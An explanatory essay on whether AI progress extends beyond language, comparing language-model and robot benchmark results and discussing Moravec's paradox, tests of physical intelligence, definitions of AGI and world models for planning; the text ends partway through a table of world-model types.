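# World models and robotics as a test of whether AI progress extends beyond language

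## What does it mean for AI progress to extend beyond language?

Large language models are AI systems that learn mainly from text. They began by completing sentences and now write software, solve research problems in mathematics and do office work on a computer. Robotics is the older effort to build machines that do useful things in the physical world. World models are learned models that predict how an environment will change or, in the strict sense, how it will change as a result of given actions. Work on them connects language models and robotics, since a machine that can predict the effects of its movements can choose them better. Researchers disagree about whether language models are progressing in general intelligence or in something narrower, and robots are an obvious way to test this.

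In figures available in late 2026, AI models appear to do much better at mathematics and professional work than robots do at household tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* gives a score of 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November 2026. The test gives partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, so 78.3% is not the share of assignments that the model finishes. Robots succeed at 12% of household tasks, according to a much-quoted figure from *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

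The 12% figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the best team achieved 12.4% full-task success, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Stanford HAI describes these as real household tasks, but BEHAVIOR-1K runs in simulation, so the figure measures how often a virtual robot completes a whole chore.

Physical robots can perform much better when the job is narrow. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a robot-control model, on 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), a humanoid robot running this model had a 96% success rate on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. Its job was to take metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and place them in trays in the order each vehicle needs. The figure is DeepMind's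 own and comes from a pilot.

Language models look much weaker when graded on whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a test of six models on its own staff's work. None of the six, which included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, met the institute's standard for employees.

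The size of the gap depends heavily on which scores are compared. FrontierMath against BEHAVIOR-1K gives 98 to 12, but FrontierMath against the Mercedes-Benz pilot gives 98 to 96, and freelance projects against household chores gives 15.8 to 12.4. The last two comparisons pair similar kinds of task. Mathematics problems and trays of brackets are both tightly specified, while freelance projects and chores are both long and offer many chances to fail. Even the comparison with freelance work makes robots look better than they are, because clients pay trained professionals for that work, while most ten-year-olds can clear a table.

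### A cup and a dishwasher

Suppose a two-armed robot in a kitchen is told to "put the cup in the dishwasher". Its computer receives an observation, which consists of camera images, the angle of every joint and perhaps readings from force sensors in the fingers. Many times a second, it sends out an action, which might be a new target position for each joint and a new opening width for the gripper. The policy is the function that turns the observation, and usually an instruction, into the next action. Given an observation o and an instruction ℓ, the policy π assigns a probability π(a | o, ℓ) to each action a the robot could take next.

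Engineers often write a policy by hand for a fixed arm on an assembly line. For a kitchen, where the cup's position varies, they mostly want to train the policy, using methods that overlap with those behind language models.

A language model's training begins with next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, to reduce the loss

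L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that did in fact come next. Nobody has to label anything, so developers can use nearly all the text they can get. A model that predicts dishwasher manuals well will have picked up along the way that cups go upside down on the top rack. Developers call this stage pretraining, because it comes before anyone has fixed a particular use. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions politely.

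Imitation learning works much the same way with movements. A person controls the robot's arms remotely and puts the cup in the dishwasher a few hundred times, and each recording (a demonstration) pairs the observations with the actions the person took. Training then reduces −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) over the recordings. This is nearly the same formula as for text, since in both cases the model learns to predict what came next in a record of what people did. The resemblance is a large part of why people expect the language-model approach to carry over to robots. The weakness of imitation is that demonstrations mostly show things going well. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the next camera image looks unlike anything in the recordings, the next action is a worse guess, and the error grows.

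In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own attempts. It acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely; formally, training maximizes the expected sum of rewards. For the cup, the reward could be 1 if it ends up unbroken in the rack and 0 otherwise. Companies also train language models this way. A proof checker or a set of software tests can compute the reward automatically, and thousands of attempts can run at once. A robot arm can only make attempts as fast as physical objects can move, and someone has to put the cup back on the counter after each one. Simulation partly avoids these limits, but the simulated kitchen only roughly matches the real one.

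Interpreting robot results also requires knowing whether the robot works in open or closed loop. In open loop, it takes one picture, computes the whole sequence of movements and carries it out without looking again. If the cup slips, the arm continues to the dishwasher without it. In closed loop, the robot keeps observing, and each new observation can change what it does next. Many systems fall between the two. Their policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot looks again when the chunk runs out.

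Evaluations can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop evaluation scores predictions on fixed inputs, for instance by checking how closely a policy's output matches a recorded demonstration. A closed-loop evaluation scores how the system performs when it has to act and respond to the results. A policy can do well on recordings and still drop cups, because the recordings don't include the consequences of its own mistakes.

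Language models also do closed-loop tasks, so the closed loop alone doesn't separate robotics from language. OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks across operating systems, where every click changes the screen. Stanford HAI reported that accuracy on it rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% during 2025. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a later version of the test, OSWorld 2.1.

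Timing is the harder requirement for a robot. A computer desktop usually stays the same until the next click, but a tipping cup keeps falling while the robot decides what to do. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an average error of 0.96 seconds for a model identifying when an event occurs. That error is small enough for noticing that a dishwasher door is open but far too large for catching a cup. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands further, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

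Software also allows far more parallel work than physical tasks, which each need their own space and equipment when done at the same time. In one experiment, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days of writing, testing and reviewing code, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The resulting system boots on a laptop.

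### Recipe, knowledge, competence

People who ask whether AI progress extends beyond language may be asking about the training recipe, the knowledge inside the models, or how good robots are getting. Each question needs different evidence.

One question is whether large-scale pretraining on varied data, the recipe that worked for text, also works for physical tasks. The best evidence would come from an experiment that keeps the robot, the model design and the test fixed, increases the amount and variety of training data, and measures the success rate in kitchens that the data did not include. If the success rate kept rising as data was added, that would mean the recipe carries over. If success rose only on the tasks in the data, robot learning would automate one job at a time, which may be profitable but is not what happened with text.

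A weaker sign is how little time and data a pretrained model needs to learn something new. Parada (2026), who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the smallest model in that family adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Pretraining should reduce the time and data needed, but nobody can tell by how much without a comparison model that wasn't pretrained.

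The Mercedes-Benz result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Infobae reported that Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's manufacturer, Apptronik, described models that improved a great deal in a few weeks of additional training and then lost little performance when moved to the factory. That is good evidence that fine-tuning works, but weaker evidence of breadth. According to UA.News, Parada herself stressed that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do many different tasks. If this trade-off persists as models and datasets grow, it counts against the recipe, because the attraction of pretraining on text was that breadth and accuracy largely rose together.

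One question is whether knowledge a model learned from text and images helps it control a robot. A controlled experiment is to train two policies on the same demonstrations, one starting from the pretrained model and the other from random parameters, and compare them on objects and instructions that weren't in the demonstrations. A less controlled experiment is to have a general-purpose language model operate a robot and observe how it performs.

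Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests the limits of the company's models, tried the rougher version on balancing a pendulum, getting legged robots to walk and navigate, and grasping objects with an arm. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. This is roughly what one would expect from the cup example, since text contains plenty about which way up a cup goes in the rack and very little about how hard to squeeze it.

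A newer result suggests that the useful part may be growing. Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. If the result holds on physical robots, it would be strong evidence that general AI progress carries over to robotics. But the score doesn't show whether the improvement came from a better grasp of written knowledge, better vision, or more practice on similar problems.

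The competence question is whether robots, regardless of method, are improving at a pace comparable with language systems. Answering it requires repeated measurements of the same tasks, preferably by someone other than the developer, on a scale that means the same thing for robots and language systems. Some of these measurements exist for language systems. For example, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%.

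For robots, most of the recent figures come from the companies. DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 laboratory tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task, with execution 20% to 30% faster. Gemini Robotics 2 was then less than four months old, so this is quick. The percentages are relative, though, and a success rate can only double if it starts at 50% or below. (Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*.)

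Such gains may also get harder as success rates approach 100%. Kanishka Rao, DeepMind's director of robotics, said that closing the last 4% at Mercedes-Benz would be difficult, and in a home the last 4% matters a lot. If a robot placed each item correctly 96% of the time, and its failures were independent and could not be corrected, it would load twenty items without a mistake on only 44% of evenings.

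One of the three answers can be true without the others. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the state of autonomous robots for Epoch AI in February 2026, found that navigation was in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, while most industrial and household tasks were not. Delivery robots show real competence, but their success doesn't tell us whether knowledge from text helps a robot. A developer might also pretrain on enormous amounts of robot data and video and get a capable machine without using any text, in which case the recipe would have carried over without the knowledge. Or language models might work very well as supervisors of controllers that engineers still have to build one at a time. The knowledge would then help even though the recipe had not carried over. Both could also carry over while robots still improved slowly, because hands, motors and batteries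 improve slowly.

### Where language stops

"Language" is a loose term here, because Fable 5.2 accepts images as well as text, and Google's Gemini models also work with audio and video. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), which introduced the first robot version of Gemini, describes the models' abilities as having been "largely confined to the digital realm", rather than to words. Next-token prediction also works without words, because a token can stand for a patch of an image or a small movement of a joint. Developers use this to adapt models pretrained on images and text to output robot actions. The adapted models are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

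This makes the knowledge question especially hard to answer. When a robot built on Gemini handles an unfamiliar mug, it may be relying partly on what the model learned from pictures and videos of mugs, so its success cannot show how much a model could have learned from text alone. Systems are easier to classify by their outputs than by their inputs, since they either produce symbols for a person or program to use or move things. Some cases are still awkward, such as Fable 5.2, which outputs only text and on RoboDojo needs other software to turn that text into the movements of two simulated arms.

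## Why is robotics treated as a test of general AI?

By the early 1970s, reasoning programs could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Research groups at MIT and Stanford then attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could collect information directly from the world. In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the result as a shock. He recalled that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

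### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved for it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people were still bad at it. We overlook how hard walking is because everyone can do it, while chess looks hard because our brains are poorly suited to it. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it works only because older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

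Moravec also tried to quantify the difference. He compared the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching a retina takes a billion computations per second. He scaled this up to ten trillion per second for a whole brain. He concluded that the average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. A gaming graphics card now exceeds ten trillion operations per second, but robots still drop objects, so either the estimate was much too low or computing power was never the main shortage.

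Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks the paradox is mostly an illusion. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. But researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are boring, and mostly avoid hopeless ones that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If there were a hundred tasks for each of the four combinations of easy and hard, human difficulty and AI difficulty would have no correlation. Leaving out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both would make the correlation perfectly negative.

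Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs worked where someone had specified all the rules but failed almost everywhere else, because open-ended reasoning requires common sense. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a skill that a machine can learn separately from others. His best counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as a case of the paradox until deep learning dramatically improved object recognition around 2012.

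The selection argument seems to me to refute the paradox as a general law, but not the weaker claim that some tasks are easy for nearly everyone and hard for machines that solve research mathematics. Examples are enough to show that such tasks exist, even if the sample is biased.

The evolutionary explanation fits the evidence less well. Computers became good at recognizing objects before they became good at conversation, even though sight is much older than language. If older skills were harder to automate, conversation should have come long before object recognition. Moravec's point about introspection still holds: how much effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

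A shortage of data may be a better explanation, as Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) proposes. People don't usually post instructions online for how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, partly because everyone already knows how and partly because it is hard to put into words. This explanation also fits computer vision, for which the web supplied plenty of captioned photographs. If it is right, robotics should get easier as people collect the right recordings. Physical Intelligence builds robot-control models from such recordings, so it has a commercial interest in this being true.

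The pattern also appears within robotics, which suggests that it does not simply divide minds from bodies. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, showed a conference a video of a robot skipping down a sidewalk and said it was interacting only with the ground. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Pathak contrasted this with climbing stairs or picking up a bottle, where a person uses vision to correct the movement continuously. A backflip on a flat floor resembles chess in that engineers can specify most of what matters in advance. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open-ended domains explains this case better than Moravec's distinction between thinking and moving, and it also fits the scores for language models, which are far higher on mathematics problems than on freelance projects.

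### From elephants to coffee

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built a research programme on the idea that perception and movement are the basis of intelligence. Most AI researchers of the time assumed that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, and that someone else would supply the vision system later. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world and must get them through sensors and motors rather than typed input and output.

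Like Moravec, Brooks argued from the timeline of evolution. Vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he inferred that language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once an animal can get around and survive. He rejected the opposite conclusion, that symbols were the key invention because everything sped up after they arrived, arguing that robots built around symbols performed worse than his.

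His robot Herbert wandered through offices collecting empty soda cans. It had no central model of the room, and the part of its program that found cans sent no message to the arm. The arm started reaching whenever the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

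Brooks didn't propose a threshold for generality. He thought that demonstrating generality by solving the most obscure case available was a disease, "puzzlitis", that made systems complicated and fragile. The title of his paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", comes from his remark that it would be unfair to claim an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess. The same reasoning applies to a language model that can't do a physical task such as loading a dishwasher.

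Brooks said that evidence should decide whether his hypothesis was true. Language models are strong evidence against the strict version, since they began with typed text and no sensors. Some roboticists disagree. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) presents language models as sophisticated calculators for words and argues that skill with disembodied language is not enough to show intelligence. That may be a fair criticism of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine passes if its typed conversation convinces a judge that it is human. But if no performance in text could ever count as evidence of intelligence, having a body has become part of the definition, and robotics is no longer a way to test for intelligence.

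Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient, even for researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments in them are cheap and avoid difficult physical problems that Etzioni considered peripheral to intelligence. He seems right that software is convenient, given how quickly agents that use computers have improved. But success in software can't settle his disagreement with Brooks over whether those physical problems are peripheral.

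Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the best-known pass-or-fail test. Assembly Magazine reported that he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. The usual version is harder. A question on the prediction market Manifold, where people bet on whether any robot will pass by the end of 2028, requires the robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and work out which tools and ingredients it needs. The unfamiliar house matters because a developer could rehearse for months in a copy of Wozniak's kitchen.

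In a 2025 talk, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, described a broader test that he called the physical Turing test. You leave your home in a mess after a party and come back to find it clean, with dinner on the table. If you can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work, the machine passes. This test covers many more tasks than making coffee, but the result depends on how closely you look.

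Other researchers would start with animals. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed an embodied Turing test in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. They would judge an artificial beaver on its dams and an artificial squirrel on its jumps through trees. Researchers could work up from worms and flies to rodents and primates, comparing each model with recordings of the living animal. The artificial animal may be a robot or a simulation. Using a simulation makes the test cheaper but leaves open whether a simulated beaver's skills would work in a real river.

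"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" (2023), by Anthony Zador and 26 others, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, cites Moravec for the view that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching animals' abilities, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. Language models have since become capable of a great deal of useful reasoning without first matching those abilities, though this doesn't refute the claim about what full human-level ability requires. In his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador still points to animals, noting that even simple ones navigate and forage for years without supervision, and that a brain runs on about 20 watts.

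### The Robot Olympics

The most informative of these tests so far is the "Robot Olympics" proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, a set of everyday jobs in five categories, each with bronze, silver and gold tasks. Physical Intelligence attempted them by fine-tuning a model based on π0.6, its general robot-control model. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks.

Its robots won gold in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They won silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog droppings with a bag. The policies succeeded in an average of 52% of attempts across the tasks. Average task progress, which gives credit for incomplete attempts, was 72%. The company ran the tests itself, but it didn't choose the tasks, which makes the result more convincing than a typical demonstration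 video.

The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but lacked π0.6's training on robot data. This model failed every task and averaged 9% progress. So knowledge from images and text, plus a few hours of recordings, was not enough, and experience with other robot tasks made a large difference. The comparison doesn't measure how much the images and text contributed to π0.6, because that would require a model with the same robot training but no training on images and text.

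### AGI with and without hands

Whether a robot's failure counts against artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends partly on how AGI is defined. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, has collected several definitions. One from 1997 describes systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition makes clear whether AGI needs a body. Much valuable work is physical, and whether a system that can't do physical work could still meet OpenAI's definition may depend on whether "most" is measured by hours worked or wages paid.

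Newer definitions tend to exclude physical abilities. A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind ranks systems on non-physical tasks, from "emerging" (level with an unskilled person) to "superhuman". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take a well-educated individual as the standard and deliberately measure core cognitive abilities instead of physical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, sets a higher bar in its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, where AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

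The forecasting website Metaculus includes "general robotic capabilities" among the criteria for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Given human-readable instructions, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, on its own. Developers can equip it with "appropriate actuators", so inadequate hardware wouldn't excuse a failure. But a single demonstration is enough, so a robot that succeeded once in fifty attempts would qualify. The word "general" might be meant to exclude a robot trained on hundreds of such kits, but one demonstration wouldn't show whether a robot had been trained that way.

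I think there is a good reason to leave motor skill out of a definition of intelligence, because a person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. But that person can still tell someone else how to load the dishwasher, notice that a glass is about to fall and suggest a better way to hold it. A definition can therefore exclude motor skill and still include an understanding of physical things. Forecasts for "AGI" that use different definitions aren't comparable, and two people can agree about everything a model does but disagree about whether it is AGI.

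### Hands, data or intelligence?

A robot that keeps dropping cups on the way to the dishwasher may have a gripper that is too slippery or too wide, or a policy trained on too few cups. It may also be bad at working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, which is the only one of these causes that is obviously about intelligence.

Teleoperation can help test whether a robot's hardware is causing its failures. A person remotely controls the same robot on the same task, with only its camera views and the same time limit. If the person succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts and the AI controller in 50, the hardware is good enough and most of the problem lies in the controller. If the person also succeeds in about 50, better AI may not help much until someone improves the hardware.

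An operator's success is stronger evidence than failure, because awkward controls can make a good robot look clumsy. The operator should also get no more sensory information than the policy. If a person who feels nothing through the controls can do a job, that job doesn't require the robot to have a sense of touch, although Brooks has more recently argued that touch is essential to dexterity.

The Robot Olympics show why the control matters. One of Holson's gold tasks was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, and Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Another was to peel an orange, which the robot could do only with a metal tool that the rules forbade. Failures like these would tell us nothing about the policy. For the tasks that the robot could attempt, the company gave no success rate for human operators alongside its 52%, so it is hard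 to say how much of the remaining 48% was the gripper's fault. (It has since compared a later model, π0.7, with human operators.)

Separating data from intelligence is harder, because a human operator brings both. Even a novice has spent decades picking things up. On Zador and colleagues' view, animals are also born with many of their skills, or with brains that acquire them quickly, so some of the training happened through evolution. One could instead give a new operator and a policy the same unfamiliar task and measure how much practice each needs. If the person needs ten minutes and the policy needs eight hours of recordings, the policy learns much less efficiently. Whether to call that a lack of prior data or a lack of intelligence is partly a matter of definition, since many people consider learning quickly from little experience a large part of intelligence.

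Successes need to be interpreted just as carefully. A policy that learns to turn socks inside out from eight hours of sock data may not be able to do the same with a glove. The coffee test has this problem too now that it is well known, because a company could train a robot on recordings of people making coffee in ten thousand kitchens. That robot might be able to make coffee in any kitchen but unable to make toast. Coping with a new place is one kind of generality, but compositional generalization, which means doing a new task by combining skills learned in other tasks, is closer to what people mean by general intelligence.

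A stricter test would use tasks chosen after training had ended, homes the developer had never seen, and few or no new demonstrations. A robot that did well on many such tasks would have broad physical competence that its developers could not have produced by training it for one job at a time. A pass still wouldn't show that the robot's knowledge came from language, or that the robot could do mathematics. A pass on a task that the developer had trained for supports a claim about that task and minor variations.

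If the robot failed at a task where a human operator succeeded, its controller, as trained, would lack something the task needs. That would be evidence against a claim that the system can do whatever a person can, but not against a language model's abilities in mathematics or programming. Without an operator for comparison, even the conclusion about the controller would be doubtful. A single failure is also weak evidence about the approach behind the system, since computer vision disappointed people for decades before 2012. Failures that persisted as developers added much more data and used larger models would be stronger evidence.

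## What is a world model?

A world model in the strict sense lets a robot compare several movements before it makes one. Given everything that has happened so far and a sequence of actions the agent might take, the model assigns probabilities to what the agent would observe afterwards. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, write this as

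P(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₙ | hₜ, do(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁)),

or, in words, P(future observations | history, do(actions)). The history hₜ contains every observation and action up to time t. The do(), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the agent sets the actions itself, whatever anyone would normally have done in that situation. Many world models also predict a reward, so that a planner can tell which of the possible futures is best.

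In the broad sense, a world model is anything that predicts or generates how the world might look or change, even if nobody uses it to choose actions. A program that turns the sentence "a cup slides along a table" into a convincing video qualifies. Yu and colleagues accept both the broad and the strict definitions, but they object when people treat evidence that a system meets the broad definition as evidence that it meets the strict one.

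Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, uses the term in its strict sense. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he complains that it is becoming a buzzword and describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

### Sliding a cup

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a spot that its arm can't reach, so it gives the cup a push and lets it slide. The cup should stop after 17 cm, and the edge of the table is 20 cm away. Friction uses up the cup's kinetic energy as it slides, so ½mv² = μmgd. The mass cancels, which leaves

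d = v²/(2μg),

where d is the distance, v is the launch speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is higher for rougher surfaces. This formula is a tiny world model that someone wrote by hand. A learned one would have to pick up the same relationship from recordings of pushes.

To plan with the world model, the robot's software lists candidate actions, predicts the result of each and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Suppose the candidates are launch speeds of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s, and the model uses 0.3 for μ.

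| Launch speed | Predicted distance (μ = 0.3) | Distance if μ is really 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 6 cm | 9 cm |
| 0.8 m/s | 11 cm | 16 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 17 cm | 25 cm, so the cup falls |

The planner picks 1.0 m/s. If the table is more slippery than it is in the model, the cup ends up on the floor, although 0.8 m/s would have put it within a centimetre of the goal. The robot can't correct the push once the cup has left its gripper, so it has to rely on the model's prediction.

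Not every error does this kind of damage. If the model predicted 3 cm for the slowest push instead of 6, it would be wrong by half, but the planner would still pick 1.0 m/s. If the true μ were 0.26, an error of 0.04, the cup would slide 19.6 cm, less than 3 cm further than predicted. That overshoots the target, but it is still the best of the three options. If μ were 0.25, an error of 0.05, the cup would slide 20.4 cm and fall.

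In model-based reinforcement learning, agents use learned models to plan or practise. Training usually rewards these models for being accurate on average, but average accuracy is often uncorrelated with whether a model leads to good decisions. Researchers identified this problem years ago and call it objective mismatch. A related idea, the value-equivalence principle, treats two models as interchangeable if they give the same values to all the policies under consideration, however much they differ otherwise. Judging a world model's accuracy for control therefore requires specifying which decisions it is for.

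Planning can also make a model's errors worse. A planner that searches through thousands of candidate pushes picks the one with the best predicted outcome, and sometimes that outcome looks best only because the prediction is wrong. Yu and colleagues point out that making the model more accurate on average doesn't prevent this, because the search tends to find whatever errors remain.

A model is more useful if it represents uncertainty, which is one reason the definition uses probabilities. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 for each centimetre from the goal and 100 for a fallen cup. If the model considers μ = 0.3 and μ = 0.2 equally likely, the fastest push has an expected penalty of about 50 and the middle one, at 0.8 m/s, about 3.4, so the planner picks the middle one. With these penalties, it should avoid the fastest push whenever the probability of the slippery table (μ = 0.2)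 is above about 6%.

### What usually follows and what an action causes

A model can predict recordings perfectly and still be wrong about what the robot's actions would do. Suppose a person teaches the robot by pushing the cup a few hundred times. On half the days the table is dry, with a μ of 0.3, and she pushes at 1.0 m/s. On the other days the table is damp because someone has just wiped it, and μ is 0.2. She can feel the difference, so she pushes at 0.8 m/s. The cup travels about 17 cm on dry days and 16 cm on damp ones, and it never falls.

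A model that learns from these recordings, without information about dampness, will correctly predict that the cup stops after 16 or 17 cm at either speed. It will also predict that a push at 1.0 m/s is safe, because no such push in the recordings sent the cup over the edge. But if the robot pushes at 1.0 m/s every day, the cup falls on half of the days. In the notation above, P(fall | push at 1.0 m/s) is 0, while P(fall | do(push at 1.0 m/s)) is 0.5.

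Dampness causes the trouble because it is a confounder, a factor that affects both which push the person chooses and how far the cup slides. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that, because of confounding, giving a model the recorded actions as inputs is not enough to isolate their effects.

Adding a camera that records the damp patch would remove the confounder, because the history would then contain everything that influenced the person's choice. But the recordings still wouldn't include a fast push on a damp table, so the model's prediction for one would be a guess. According to Yu and colleagues, the effects of actions can be learned from recorded data only if no hidden factor influences both the actions and the results, and the data cover the actions in question. When either condition fails, someone has to put the cup back and try different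 pushes. Choosing the speeds at random would work well here, since the dampness could no longer influence them.

Video from the internet is harder to use in this way, because it usually shows what happened without recording the actions. Developers can train another model to infer the actions from the images, but that model makes mistakes. If the resulting system then fails to predict the effect of a push, the error may come from the world model or from the model that inferred the actions.

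### From tide predictors to video generators

The idea is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by modelling reality. An organism whose head held a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. He compared this to designing the Queen Mary using a small ship in a tank, which is cheaper than experimenting with ocean liners. Because his model includes the organism's own possible actions, it is closer to the strict sense of "world model" than to the broad one.

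According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system in 1990 with an extra module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The same year, Thrun, Möller and Linden built a planner on the same principle, described in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990). One neural network proposed a plan. The software then ran the plan through a chain of learned world models and adjusted the actions to increase the predicted reward. They tested the planner on a robotics problem and on balancing a pole.

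*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the term popular. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next, on observations from simulated games. They then trained controllers inside the learned model instead of in the games. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world-model projects to this work.

The broad sense of the term spread for mostly practical reasons. Video is plentiful, while recordings with reliable labels for actions and rewards are scarce. Once video generators became good, predicting future frames began to look like a plausible way to model the world. OpenAI presented Sora, its video generator, as a step towards simulating the world, which started an argument over whether such systems are world models.

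Yu and colleagues count six different things that now share the name. The systems below are examples from their paper.

| What people call a world model | What it would provide for the sliding cup | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned environment model | Where the cup goes after a given push, and often the reward | MBPO |
| Latent imagination model | The same over many steps, in a compressed internal state | Ha and Schmidhuber's model, DreamerV3, DayDreamer |
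| Future-video predictor | A plausible video of what happens next | EVA |
| Interactive neural simulator | A video that continues according to each command | UniSim, IRASim, WorldGym |
| Latent predictive representation | Features of the coming frames, without the frames | V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel |
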